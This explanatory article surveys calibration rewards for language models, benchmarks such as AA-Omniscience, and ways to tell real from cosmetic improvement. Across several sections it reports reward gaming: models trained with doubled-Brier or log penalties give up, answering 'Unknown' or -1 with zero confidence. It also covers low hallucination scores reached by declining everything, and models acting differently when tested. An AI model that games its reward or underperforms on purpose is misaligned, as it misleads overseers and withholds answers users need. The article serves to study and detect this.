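On modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, because giving up earns more reward than trying only when the chance of success is low. The log penalty did more harm, which also fits the formula, since this penalty makes giving up worthwhile at higher chances of success. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

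The formula is worse at predicting where gaming will occur. On BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm even on hard questions, although the model got only about a third of them right and could have earned a higher reward by giving up on many. On the original HotpotQA, where the passages were complete, accuracy fell only from 66% to 65%.

On DeepMath the model did the opposite, giving up more often than the reward encouraged. Accuracy fell to zero even on easy questions, which the model otherwise got right 53% of the time. It could presumably answer some of those questions almost every time, and trying them would have earned a much higher reward.

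Tan and colleagues leave open what decides whether a model starts gaming. One possible explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit that earns reward on most questions can spread to the rest. Most BigMath questions were easy enough that trying earned more reward than giving up, while on DeepMath the model was close to the point where the two earned equal reward. Once every response to a question is wrong and given with zero confidence, the question stops contributing to training, as it does when a majority vote becomes unanimous. A model that had given up on every question would therefore get no training signal to start trying again.

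The model's initial accuracy may also matter. Under the doubled penalty, a small gain in accuracy raises the reward whenever the chance of success is above 25%, although giving up completely would earn a higher reward until that chance reaches 50%. Because training proceeds by small steps, a model that starts at 40% on a question could improve towards the right answer without ever reaching the strategy of giving up.

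### How to check a reward before using it

A developer can find out from the formula alone whether a reward makes giving up worthwhile. Tan and colleagues require three things of a reward that a model can't game in this way:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Whatever the model's chance of being right, it earns most by stating that chance.
- If the model is honest about its confidence, its average reward rises with its chance of being right.

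The second condition is the definition of a proper scoring rule, and the first follows from it. The Brier score on its own, the doubled penalty and the log penalty all violate the third.

A proper rule meets the third condition exactly when, at a confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Suppose an honest model becomes slightly more likely to be right. A few of its answers change from wrong to right, and each one changes the model's total reward by the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The model also adjusts its stated confidence, but near the best value a small adjustment barely affects the reward. The reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one increases with confidence, so if right answers don't earn less at zero confidence, they earn more at every confidence above it.

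At zero confidence, a wrong answer earns 0 under all the rewards in the first table. A right answer earns −1 under both the Brier score alone and the doubled penalty, and its reward under the log penalty falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so all three fail. With the ordinary Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns exactly 0, so this reward passes, but any heavier penalty would fail.

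The same comparison shows how to make a log penalty safe. Tan and colleagues allowed their model only 101 confidence levels, the lowest about 0.5%, and reduced the penalty's weight to about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest level then earned 0, and a wrong one earned slightly less than 0. With this version, accuracy on modified HotpotQA was 63%, 42% and 21%, about the same as with a reward for right answers only.

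A reward that never favors giving up can still train a model badly. One such reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. On DeepMath, the model trained with this reward reached only 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard questions, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% when it was rewarded only for right answers. The rule may reward early improvement too little. Going from no chance of success to a 20% chance raises the average reward by about 0.02, compared with 0.04 under the ordinary Brier penalty and 0.20 when only right answers count.

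This rule also penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence differently. If a model's true chance of being right is 50%, it loses about 1.7 times as much reward by saying 70% as by saying 30%. The Brier penalty is the same for both errors. Tan and colleagues tested a range of rewards between these and a reward for right answers only, and found that the more a reward punished overconfidence relative to underconfidence, the less confident the models tended to become. The main exception was a model that often failed to give its answers in the required format. Developers can therefore shift a model's confidence through their choice of reward, much as a warning about overconfidence shifts people's.

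### What the ordinary Brier penalty achieved

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had tested the ordinary penalty a year earlier on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of these came with both passages needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then stated its confidence.

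The table compares this model with one trained only for right answers. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 50% means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

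| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Gap | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Before training | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Six unfamiliar sets | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

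On HotpotQA, the penalty nearly removed the gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the six unfamiliar sets, which covered trivia, maths, science and common sense, it halved the gap, but the remaining 21 points is still a lot. If a model gives 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, a user who acts only on answers with at least 75% confidence will act on many that are less reliable than that threshold implies.

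Training on maths gave similar results. The penalty reduced the gap from 26 points to 10 on maths tests, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 73%, but left a gap of 25 points on unfamiliar subjects.

The model rewarded for calibrated confidence learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not learn to answer more HotpotQA questions correctly. The model trained only for right answers could not tell them apart, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%. The calibration reward did more than relabel confidence levels, since relabelling can't separate answers that already have the same confidence.

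The solutions probably already contained much of the information needed to separate right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers trained a second model to read the first one's solutions and predict which were right. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as the model with the Brier penalty, with a gap of 7 points and a score of 66% in the last column. So the penalty taught a single model to report signs of correctness that the solutions contained. On unfamiliar questions, however, the second model scored only 58%, compared with 68% for the model with the penalty.

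The model's written analysis did less to reduce the gap than the reward did. When the researchers asked the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty, its gap fell only from 37 points to 34. When they told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip the analysis, its gap rose from 3 points to 9.

Better-calibrated confidence can produce more right answers if it is used to choose between a model's answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Across seven sets of questions, this vote was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. A confident minority could outvote an unsure majority, which is impossible under majority-vote reward.

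The training also made the model's probabilities more coherent, although the reward never compared one answer with another. When a model gives several different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidence in them should sum to no more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, so the model could still express high confidence in two contradictory answers. Even then, they exceeded 1 by much less than the sums for the model trained only for right answers.

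A smaller gap did not always mean a better model. In the maths experiments, the version with the smallest gap on unfamiliar subjects, 18 points, was also the least accurate, at 43.8%. This version was first trained on examples of good uncertainty analysis. The researchers read its responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently a habit from training on maths. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

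### Why the log penalty failed on one task and not another

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tested the log penalty, with two very different results.

In the first task, which was artificial, a hidden process picked one of five options on each draw, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The model saw zero to five past draws and had to predict the next one. With so few draws, even the best guess usually had a low chance of being right. The instructions allowed the model to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0.

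With the log penalty, the model soon answered −1 to nearly every question. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and calibration error were also 0, the best possible score on both. With the ordinary Brier penalty, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an average gap of only 2 points between its confidence and its accuracy.

On the second task, HotpotQA, the model with the log penalty reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the model with the Brier penalty. The log-penalty model's gap was 7 points. The researchers saw no sign of gaming and suggested that gaming depends on the questions and the size of the model.

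Tan and colleagues' later results support the first part of this explanation. With the same log penalty, their model kept its accuracy on the original HotpotQA but lost most of it on the modified version. Missing passages make a question much harder to answer, which makes giving up a better option. The artificial task had the same feature, and its instructions also showed the model exactly how to give up.

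That leaves a puzzle, because the model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had also trained on questions with missing passages. It had 7 billion parameters and Tan and colleagues' model had 3 billion, so more of those questions may have been worth attempting. Another possible reason is that the main HotpotQA test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* used only questions with both necessary passages, so a model that had learned to give up when passages were missing could still have done well. The two studies also differed in their training methods and prompts, and neither varied only the model's size, so the role of size remains a guess.

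### Calibrated confidence that separates nothing

A model can also satisfy a calibration check while attempting every question if it gives every answer the same confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty had a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only for right answers. But a model with 62.1% accuracy that gave every answer 62.1% confidence would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement was available without distinguishing between answers.

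Another experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* came close to this. The researchers took the model they had already trained for right answers and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero, as the formula predicts, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

They then applied the same reward only to the part of the response that contained the analysis and the confidence, leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the training. This removed the opportunity to give up, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The gap was 8 points, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right. But it had learned very little about which answers were right, since a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

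The Brier score rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones, so this result reflects a failure to learn rather than a flaw in the reward. The researchers suspect that the earlier training left too little variety in the model's responses, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

Some older methods for training classifiers don't reward separation at all. Developers add a penalty for calibration error to the usual loss:

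total loss = classification loss + λ × calibration error

If 30% of the pictures show a dog, a classifier can bring the penalty to zero by giving every picture a 30% chance of showing one. Only the first term rewards it for using what is in the picture. If λ is too large, the classifier may get worse at separating pictures with dogs from those without, because shrinking every probability towards the average is an easy way to reduce the penalty. A Brier penalty is safer because it still fully penalizes the constant answer for failing to separate them.

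*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of the constant answer. A language model with no knowledge of a language could give every possible text the same probability and have zero error on the paper's simple measure of calibration.

A model that always states about the same confidence can also appear well calibrated by luck, when its accuracy happens to match. All the models in *Beyond Binary Rewards* were right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life. The model trained only for right answers appeared well calibrated there because it stated a confidence of 85% to 100%, as it did everywhere. On the other unfamiliar sets, that confidence was far too high.

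### Stating the cost of a mistake

A model should sometimes say it doesn't know. A user who asks for the dose of a medicine would rather hear "I don't know" than a guess with a 30% chance of being right. The ordinary reward for right answers discourages this, because a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared models to students who guess on hard exam questions.

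In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes. A ranking by accuracy still puts o4-mini first, because it got slightly more questions right.

They propose telling the model, as part of the question, how much a mistake will cost. The user or examiner picks a threshold t, and the model earns

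- 1 for a right answer,
- 0 for declining to answer,
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

When t is 75%, the model loses 3 points for a mistake. If it had a 60% chance of being right, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. If its chance were exactly 75%, answering and declining would both average 0. When t is zero, there is no penalty for mistakes, so the model should always give its best guess.

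Kalai and colleagues tried this kind of scoring on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. With this method, the model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered all four models' scores. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, because some of the answers it withheld would have been right. When questions came with a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores as well.

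Stating the penalty for mistakes also helped without the method. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did, so the model adjusted how readily it answered. But it didn't adjust enough when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. At those penalties, all four models scored below zero without the method and would have done better by declining every question.

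A single threshold gives a model little reason to learn exact probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a similar reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a mistake. The model only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above 50%. When the researchers later asked for its confidence on HotpotQA, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 31 points, not much better than the 37 points of the model trained only for right answers.

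Using many thresholds solves this problem. Suppose a model states 70% confidence, and the trainers then draw a threshold at random. If the threshold is below 70%, they count the answer; otherwise, they treat the model as having declined. This rewards the model for stating its exact chance of being right, because any other figure would make it answer at some thresholds where it should decline, or decline at some where it should answer. It also gives the model no reason to fail on purpose, because at every threshold a better chance of being right either helps or makes no difference.

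Tan and colleagues proved that every reward that meets their conditions is equivalent to a mixture of such thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The ordinary Brier penalty, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, is a mixture in which low thresholds are the most common. Making all thresholds equally common gives the rule that trained poorly on DeepMath.

Under threshold scoring, when a model declines to answer, it does so openly, whereas a model that games its reward gives wrong answers with a stated confidence of zero. Threshold scoring also lets the penalty for a mistake vary with the question. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a model something, so the model still has to judge how much a mistake would matter.

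## How can cosmetic improvement be told from real improvement?

A calibration check can't tell cosmetic improvement from real improvement, because either can reduce calibration error to zero. A tester has to find out whether the assessor now distinguishes cases it used to confuse, and whether a simple correction to its old answers would have produced as much improvement.

### One hundred events

Suppose an assessor gives probabilities for 100 events, half of which happen. Of the 50 events given 0.9, 35 happen, and of the 50 given 0.1, 15 happen. Feedback then shows that these probabilities are too extreme.

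The assessor might keep the same two groups and give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A more timid assessor might say 0.5 for every event. Another might study the subject and sort the events better, so that 45 of the 50 events given 0.9 happen and only 5 of the 50 given 0.1 do. In the table, accuracy is the share of events for which the assessor's probability was on the right side of 50%.

| What the assessor does | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
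|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback: says 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Relabels to 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Says 0.5 throughout | none | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learns the subject, says 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The variability of the outcomes is 0.25 in every row, so each Brier score is 0.25 plus the calibration error minus the discrimination.

After feedback, all three assessors are perfectly calibrated. Discrimination stays the same for the one who relabels, falls to zero for the one who always says 0.5, and quadruples for the one who learns. The Brier score is harder to interpret. It improves for the assessor who only relabels, and the assessor who always says 0.5 scores the same as the original assessor, whose overconfidence worsened the score by exactly as much as their knowledge improved it.

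### Accuracy beside the check

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy and discrimination next to any score for calibration or consistency. A model that chooses its own answers can raise its discrimination by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence, so accuracy is needed to detect this.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a good example of a test that needs both figures. The company compares AI models, and this test asks them hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, the models have no search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. If a model gives c right answers, p partly right ones and i wrong ones, and declines a questions, then

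accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, which also include those it declined or got partly right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

The table shows results from autumn 2026 as counts per 100 questions. The figures for the first three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some of the counts, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1, are approximate because they were calculated from the published figures.

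| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| A model that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answered about 40 more questions per 100, about 20 of them right and 20 wrong, which cancelled out. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the penalty were three points, Argon would score 42 and Fable 5.1 only 2, unless Fable 5.1 declined more often when told of the penalty. With no penalty, Fable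 5.1 would score 68 and Argon 48.

A model could also get a low hallucination rate by declining questions at random. If Fable 5.1 randomly withheld half its answers, it would give 34 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would drop from 69% to 17%, but still only about 76% of the answers it gave would be right. About 96% of Argon's answers were right, so Argon must be good at telling which answers it knows. This percentage should be reported with the number of questions answered, because a model that answered one easy question and declined the rest would score 100%.

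Some models with low hallucination rates answer few questions correctly. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 a rate of 81%, but Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. When the models did answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%, excluding partly right answers, so Haiku's answers were no more trustworthy. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

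Conversely, a model can be highly accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

Accuracy also helps to explain a change in hallucination rate from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and modestly higher accuracy. If the new model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also had a low rate, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put its accuracy 5 points below that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It may therefore have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

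Even a ranking that uses both accuracy and hallucination rate can reward a model that knows nothing. In 2025, a model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and come fourth out of 36, because only three models scored above zero. It would now be far behind the leaders on net score. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index weights the two figures separately instead of using the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for the second part, while Claude Fable 5.1's figures would earn it about 8.4 points for both parts together.

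### Comparison with a constant answer

An assessor who knows only how often events of a certain kind happen can give that frequency as the probability in every case. If the frequency is r, this constant answer has a Brier score of r(1 − r). Anyone who claims to know more about individual cases should be able to get a lower, and so better, score.

The comparison matters most when events are rare, as with Yates's first diagnostician, whose low Brier score was still worse than the base rate's.

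When Paleka and colleagues studied whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, they left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, including a simple version of Llama-3.1-8B. They did this because very weak forecasters would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger than it was. The cut-off is lenient unless about half the events happen, because otherwise a forecaster could beat 0.25 by giving the base rate as its answer to every question.

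Comparing raw Brier scores can also hide knowledge. In the 100-event example, the original assessor is right 70% of the time but only ties with the constant answer. Correcting the assessor's overconfidence before comparing the scores reveals what they know.

### Comparison with repaired old answers

The most informative comparison is with the assessor's own old answers after a mechanical correction. If the assessor does no better than this after feedback, they have learned only to relabel. The test has four steps:

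1. Take old answers to questions with known outcomes, and fit a recalibration curve that turns each stated probability into the frequency with which such events happened.
2. Put new questions to the assessor as it was before feedback and as it is afterwards.
3. Correct the old version's answers with the curve.
4. Compare their Brier score with that of the new version.

In the 100-event example, the curve turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3, which gives the old answers a Brier score of 0.21. The assessor who relabelled also scores 0.21, so feedback achieved nothing that the curve could not. The assessor who learned the subject scores 0.09, a total improvement of 0.16. Relabelling could have produced 0.04 of that, but the other 0.12 required better sorting of the events.

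When an assessor uses many different probabilities, there may be too few answers at each one to correct it separately. A tester can then fit one smooth curve to all of them, such as

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

where p is the stated probability and q the corrected one. The number a stretches or shrinks the probabilities, and b moves them all up or down. In the example a is about 0.39 and b is zero. The same curve would turn 0.99 into about 0.85 and 0.6 into 0.54.

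The second step is easy with a model, because developers can keep a copy from before the training. People can't return to their earlier state, so researchers need to correct the answers of a randomly chosen group that gets no feedback.

It is fairer to correct the new answers too. Suppose an assessor learns something about the subject but also becomes more sure of themselves, as the students did after the art history lecture. They now say 100% or 0% for each of the 100 events and are right 75% of the time. Their Brier score is still 0.25, so they seem to have learned nothing. Correcting the new answers with their own curve would bring the score to 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the corrected old answers, which shows that the assessor has learned something but now needs feedback on calibration.

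Coherent projection is the matching repair for coherence feedback. Suppose the original assessor also gave the probability that each event would not happen, and said 0.5 every time. Projection turns 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.7 and 0.3, and turns 0.1 and 0.5 into 0.3 and 0.7. The Brier score for the original 100 probabilities again falls from 0.25 to 0.21. An assessor who reaches 0.21 after a course in coherence has therefore improved no more than this arithmetic would have improved their original answers.

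When a model has been trained to agree with itself, its single responses can be compared with a majority vote over many responses from the old version. If they only match that vote, training has made voting unnecessary, but the match is not evidence that the model knows more.

None of these baselines uses all the information in the old answers. A curve uses only the stated probability, but the assessor's written reasons may already contain signs that an answer is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a second model could predict which answers were right from the first model's solutions. An assessor that learns to read such signs can do better than the curve. Its confidence is then more useful, but it doesn't necessarily know more about the subject.

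### New questions, formats and checks

If feedback reveals the outcomes of the 100 events, an assessor can memorise them and get a perfect score when the same events come up again. Using new questions prevents this. Artificial Analysis checked for memorisation by comparing 86 models' net scores on published questions with their scores on questions it had kept private. Training on the published questions should have raised the scores on them, but those scores were 0.2 points lower on average. The two sets of scores also correlated at 0.991, so few models can have gained much from seeing the questions.

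Forecasting questions must be new to both versions of a model. Paleka and colleagues used only events from after the training data of all their models ended. They point out that a stronger model can still get a worse Brier score if its data end earlier, because it has missed more of the news. A developer who adds recent data at the same time as calibration training could wrongly credit the training with what the model learned from the news.

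Testing people with new questions in the old format can fail to reveal a habit that helps only in that format. Kelly and Mandel found that a course for intelligence analysts improved their performance on one question format and worsened it on another. In the 100-event example, a tester could ask for probabilities on one set of events, choices between two outcomes on another, and bets on a third. Someone who has learned the subject should do better on all three, while someone who has only learned to say 0.7 instead of 0.9 may place more sensible bets but should not choose outcomes any better.

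The final check should also use different rules from those used in training. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's probabilities so that those of an event and its opposite summed to 1, the forecaster did better on that rule but not reliably on rules not used in the adjustment. A tester can keep some rules out of training and use them only at the end. Success on those rules suggests that the assessor has learned something broader than the trained rules, though it may still be mistaken.

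### False feedback

Deliberately false feedback can show how far assessors simply follow what they are told. Suppose many assessors judge events as the original assessor in the example did. A randomly chosen half see the true result, that 70% of the events they called 0.9 happened. The other half see a false figure of 50%. On the next set of events, the first group gives events of this kind an average probability of 0.70, and the second gives them 0.54. The averages differ by 0.16 and the feedback differed by 0.20, so the assessors followed about 80% of the difference in feedback.

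If assessors follow false figures as readily as true ones, their improvement after true feedback probably came from copying the figures they were given. In Clauser's study, for example, physicians adjusted their estimates to fit falsified examination data. Copying can still be reasonable, because few people keep a record of their forecasts to check a calibration graph against.

The test measures how much an assessor relies on feedback, but can't show how much they know about the subject. It leaves people with false beliefs about their own ability, which researchers have to correct afterwards. Researchers also have to keep the altered answers out of real decisions.

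A developer can train a second copy of the model on rewards shuffled at random among its responses. Any improvement that also appears in this copy can't come from information the rewards carried about the answers. This control is especially worth running with Qwen models, which can improve even on shuffled rewards.

### Breaking results down by difficulty

A tester should report accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions, because an average can hide that a model has given up mainly on the hard ones. One model did this when Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty.

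Refusals also need to be counted separately for easy and hard questions, because the overall refusal rate can hide what changed. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each, and before training a model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. After training, it declines 40% of all questions. If it declines 40% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, it has become more cautious in general and is probably withholding many right answers. If it declines 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, it has learned something about where it tends to fail.

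The tester has to decide which questions are hard without using the answers that will be compared. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. If the tester labels the questions it got wrong "hard" and the rest "easy", then asks them all again without training the model in between, it will get about half of each group right. It will seem to have gained about 50 percentage points on the hard questions and lost about 50 on the easy ones. The tester can avoid this by using a separate batch of answers, or another model's results, to sort the questions.

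A breakdown by difficulty will not detect harm that falls equally on all questions, so overall accuracy still has to stand beside it.

### Agreement against accuracy

When most training questions have no known answers, a developer can set aside a small number that do and leave them out of training. Plotting agreement and accuracy on this set during training shows whether the two rise together.

Agreement alone can be interpreted in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues report that the developers of the majority-vote method TTRL saw the pull towards a shared answer as a sign of useful learning, because a wrong majority answer can still correctly discourage other wrong answers. Yang and colleagues see it as a major reason such training stalls early. Plotting accuracy alongside agreement can show which interpretation fits a particular run. In Yang and colleagues' plot, accuracy stopped improving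 soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

It also helps to count how many answers are right among the questions on which the model's responses almost all agree. Suppose that before training, the responses agree on 40 of 100 questions and are right on 36 of those. After training, they agree on 95 and are right on 60 of those. The model's overall accuracy may have gone up, but agreement has become a much weaker sign that an answer is right, because the agreed answers are now right only 63% of the time, down from 90%.

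A set of 100 questions is enough to catch a model that answers 0 to everything, but too small to detect modest gains, because an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the developer also uses the set to decide when to stop training, the final score on it will be slightly too high, so the developer needs a fresh set for the last test.

### Errors in the measurements

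Calibration estimates are noisy even in the 100-event example. If events given a probability of 0.7 really have a 70% chance of happening, the share of 50 such events that happen will still fall outside 57% to 83% about one time in twenty. With only ten events, that range widens to 41% to 99%, so a bumpy calibration graph may be due only to luck.

The relabelled answers score 0.04 better than the original ones. If both sets cover the same 100 events, the standard error of this difference is about 0.018, so the gain is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If the assessor judges a different 100 events after the feedback, the standard error rises to about 0.041 and the gain can no longer be distinguished from chance. Detecting it would then take about 420 events in each set. Models can answer the same questions before and after training, as long as those questions are kept out of the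 training. People may remember the questions, so experiments on people usually need far more judgements to detect the same effect.

Repeating a test many times doesn't make up for having few questions. Yang and colleagues averaged 16 runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and their method scored about 1.5 points higher than majority-vote training. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gain is less than half a problem. Averaging reduces the noise from variation in the model's responses, but a different set of 30 problems might have given a different result.

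Discrimination scores have the weakness that may have affected Sharp and colleagues' study: using more probabilities inflates them. If an assessor knows nothing and scatters N events at random over K different probabilities, the expected discrimination is

r(1 − r) × (K − 1) / (N − 1)

where r is the share of events that happen. For the 100 events, this is only 0.0025 with two probabilities but 0.025 with eleven, more than half of what the original assessor achieved through knowledge. Someone who gave each event a slightly different probability, such as 0.501 and 0.502, would appear to have perfect discrimination. Their calibration error would rise by the same amount, so the Brier score would not be fooled.

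Testers can give everyone the same short list of probabilities to choose from. They can also use the measure from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which here is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. Random answers average 50% on this measure, however many different probabilities an assessor uses.

Coherence scores are noisy too. Paleka and colleagues account for this by imagining a forecaster that simulates many possible futures and reports how often each event occurs. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite might not sum to exactly 1 if it ran separate simulations for each question. One of their measures counts how many standard deviations a real forecaster's answers are from what this imaginary one would give, so small inconsistencies count for little.

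The answer key can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues used a program to determine the outcomes of their news questions, and estimated that it was wrong less than 5% of the time. If 5% of outcomes were recorded incorrectly, even a perfect forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.05.

Such errors matter most for models that rarely make mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September 2026 and 4% in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that, in between, it had removed questions that were too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. Argon had given only about seven or eight wrong answers per 100 questions on the old version, so a few faulty questions could have accounted for many of them. Whatever caused the drop, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

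A model may also behave differently on a test than in ordinary use. The instructions for AA-Omniscience tell models that declining is better than being wrong, which few users would say. A model could learn to be careful when it sees such a warning and still guess when it doesn't. A tester can check for this by putting the same questions into ordinary requests, without the warning, and comparing the refusals. The warning also sets no confidence threshold for answering, so two models that are equally good at judging what they know could still decline at different rates.

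### When the truth never becomes known

Some questions will never have an answer key, and others will take years to resolve. Without outcomes, none of the tests of accuracy and discrimination can be run, and even the best and worst informed assessors in the 100-event example may be impossible to tell apart. The original assessor and the one who learned the subject both say 0.9 for 50 events and 0.1 for the other 50. Only the outcomes show that the first is right 70% of the time and the second 90%.

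The spread of an assessor's probabilities gives some information even when outcomes are unknown. For a perfectly calibrated assessor, discrimination equals the variance of the stated probabilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Equal numbers of 0.7 and 0.3 answers have a variance of 0.2², or 0.04, which matches the discrimination in the table. Equal numbers of 0.9 and 0.1 answers have a variance of 0.16. This equals the discrimination of the assessor who learned, but is four times that of the original assessor, who was not calibrated. An assessor who always says 0.5 is easy to spot because the variance is zero.

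A tester could check an assessor's calibration on similar questions that resolve soon, then use the spread of the long-range forecasts to estimate how well they separate events that will happen from those that won't. This works only if calibration carries over from one set of questions to the other, and it often doesn't. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for example, the calibration of the model trained with the Brier penalty didn't carry over to unfamiliar questions.

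Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar step for consistency. They found that consistency correlated with accuracy on questions that resolved within a few months, and they expect the correlation to hold for better forecasters and more distant events. Nobody can check this for their questions about 2028 until those resolve. They also measured the correlation in forecasters that had not trained on the checks, and it could weaken once developers start to reward models for passing them.

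Agreement between assessors can help if they have different sources of information. Two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis give better evidence than one doctor asked twice, but not if both learned the same mistaken rule at medical school. Language models often train on much the same text, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it seems.
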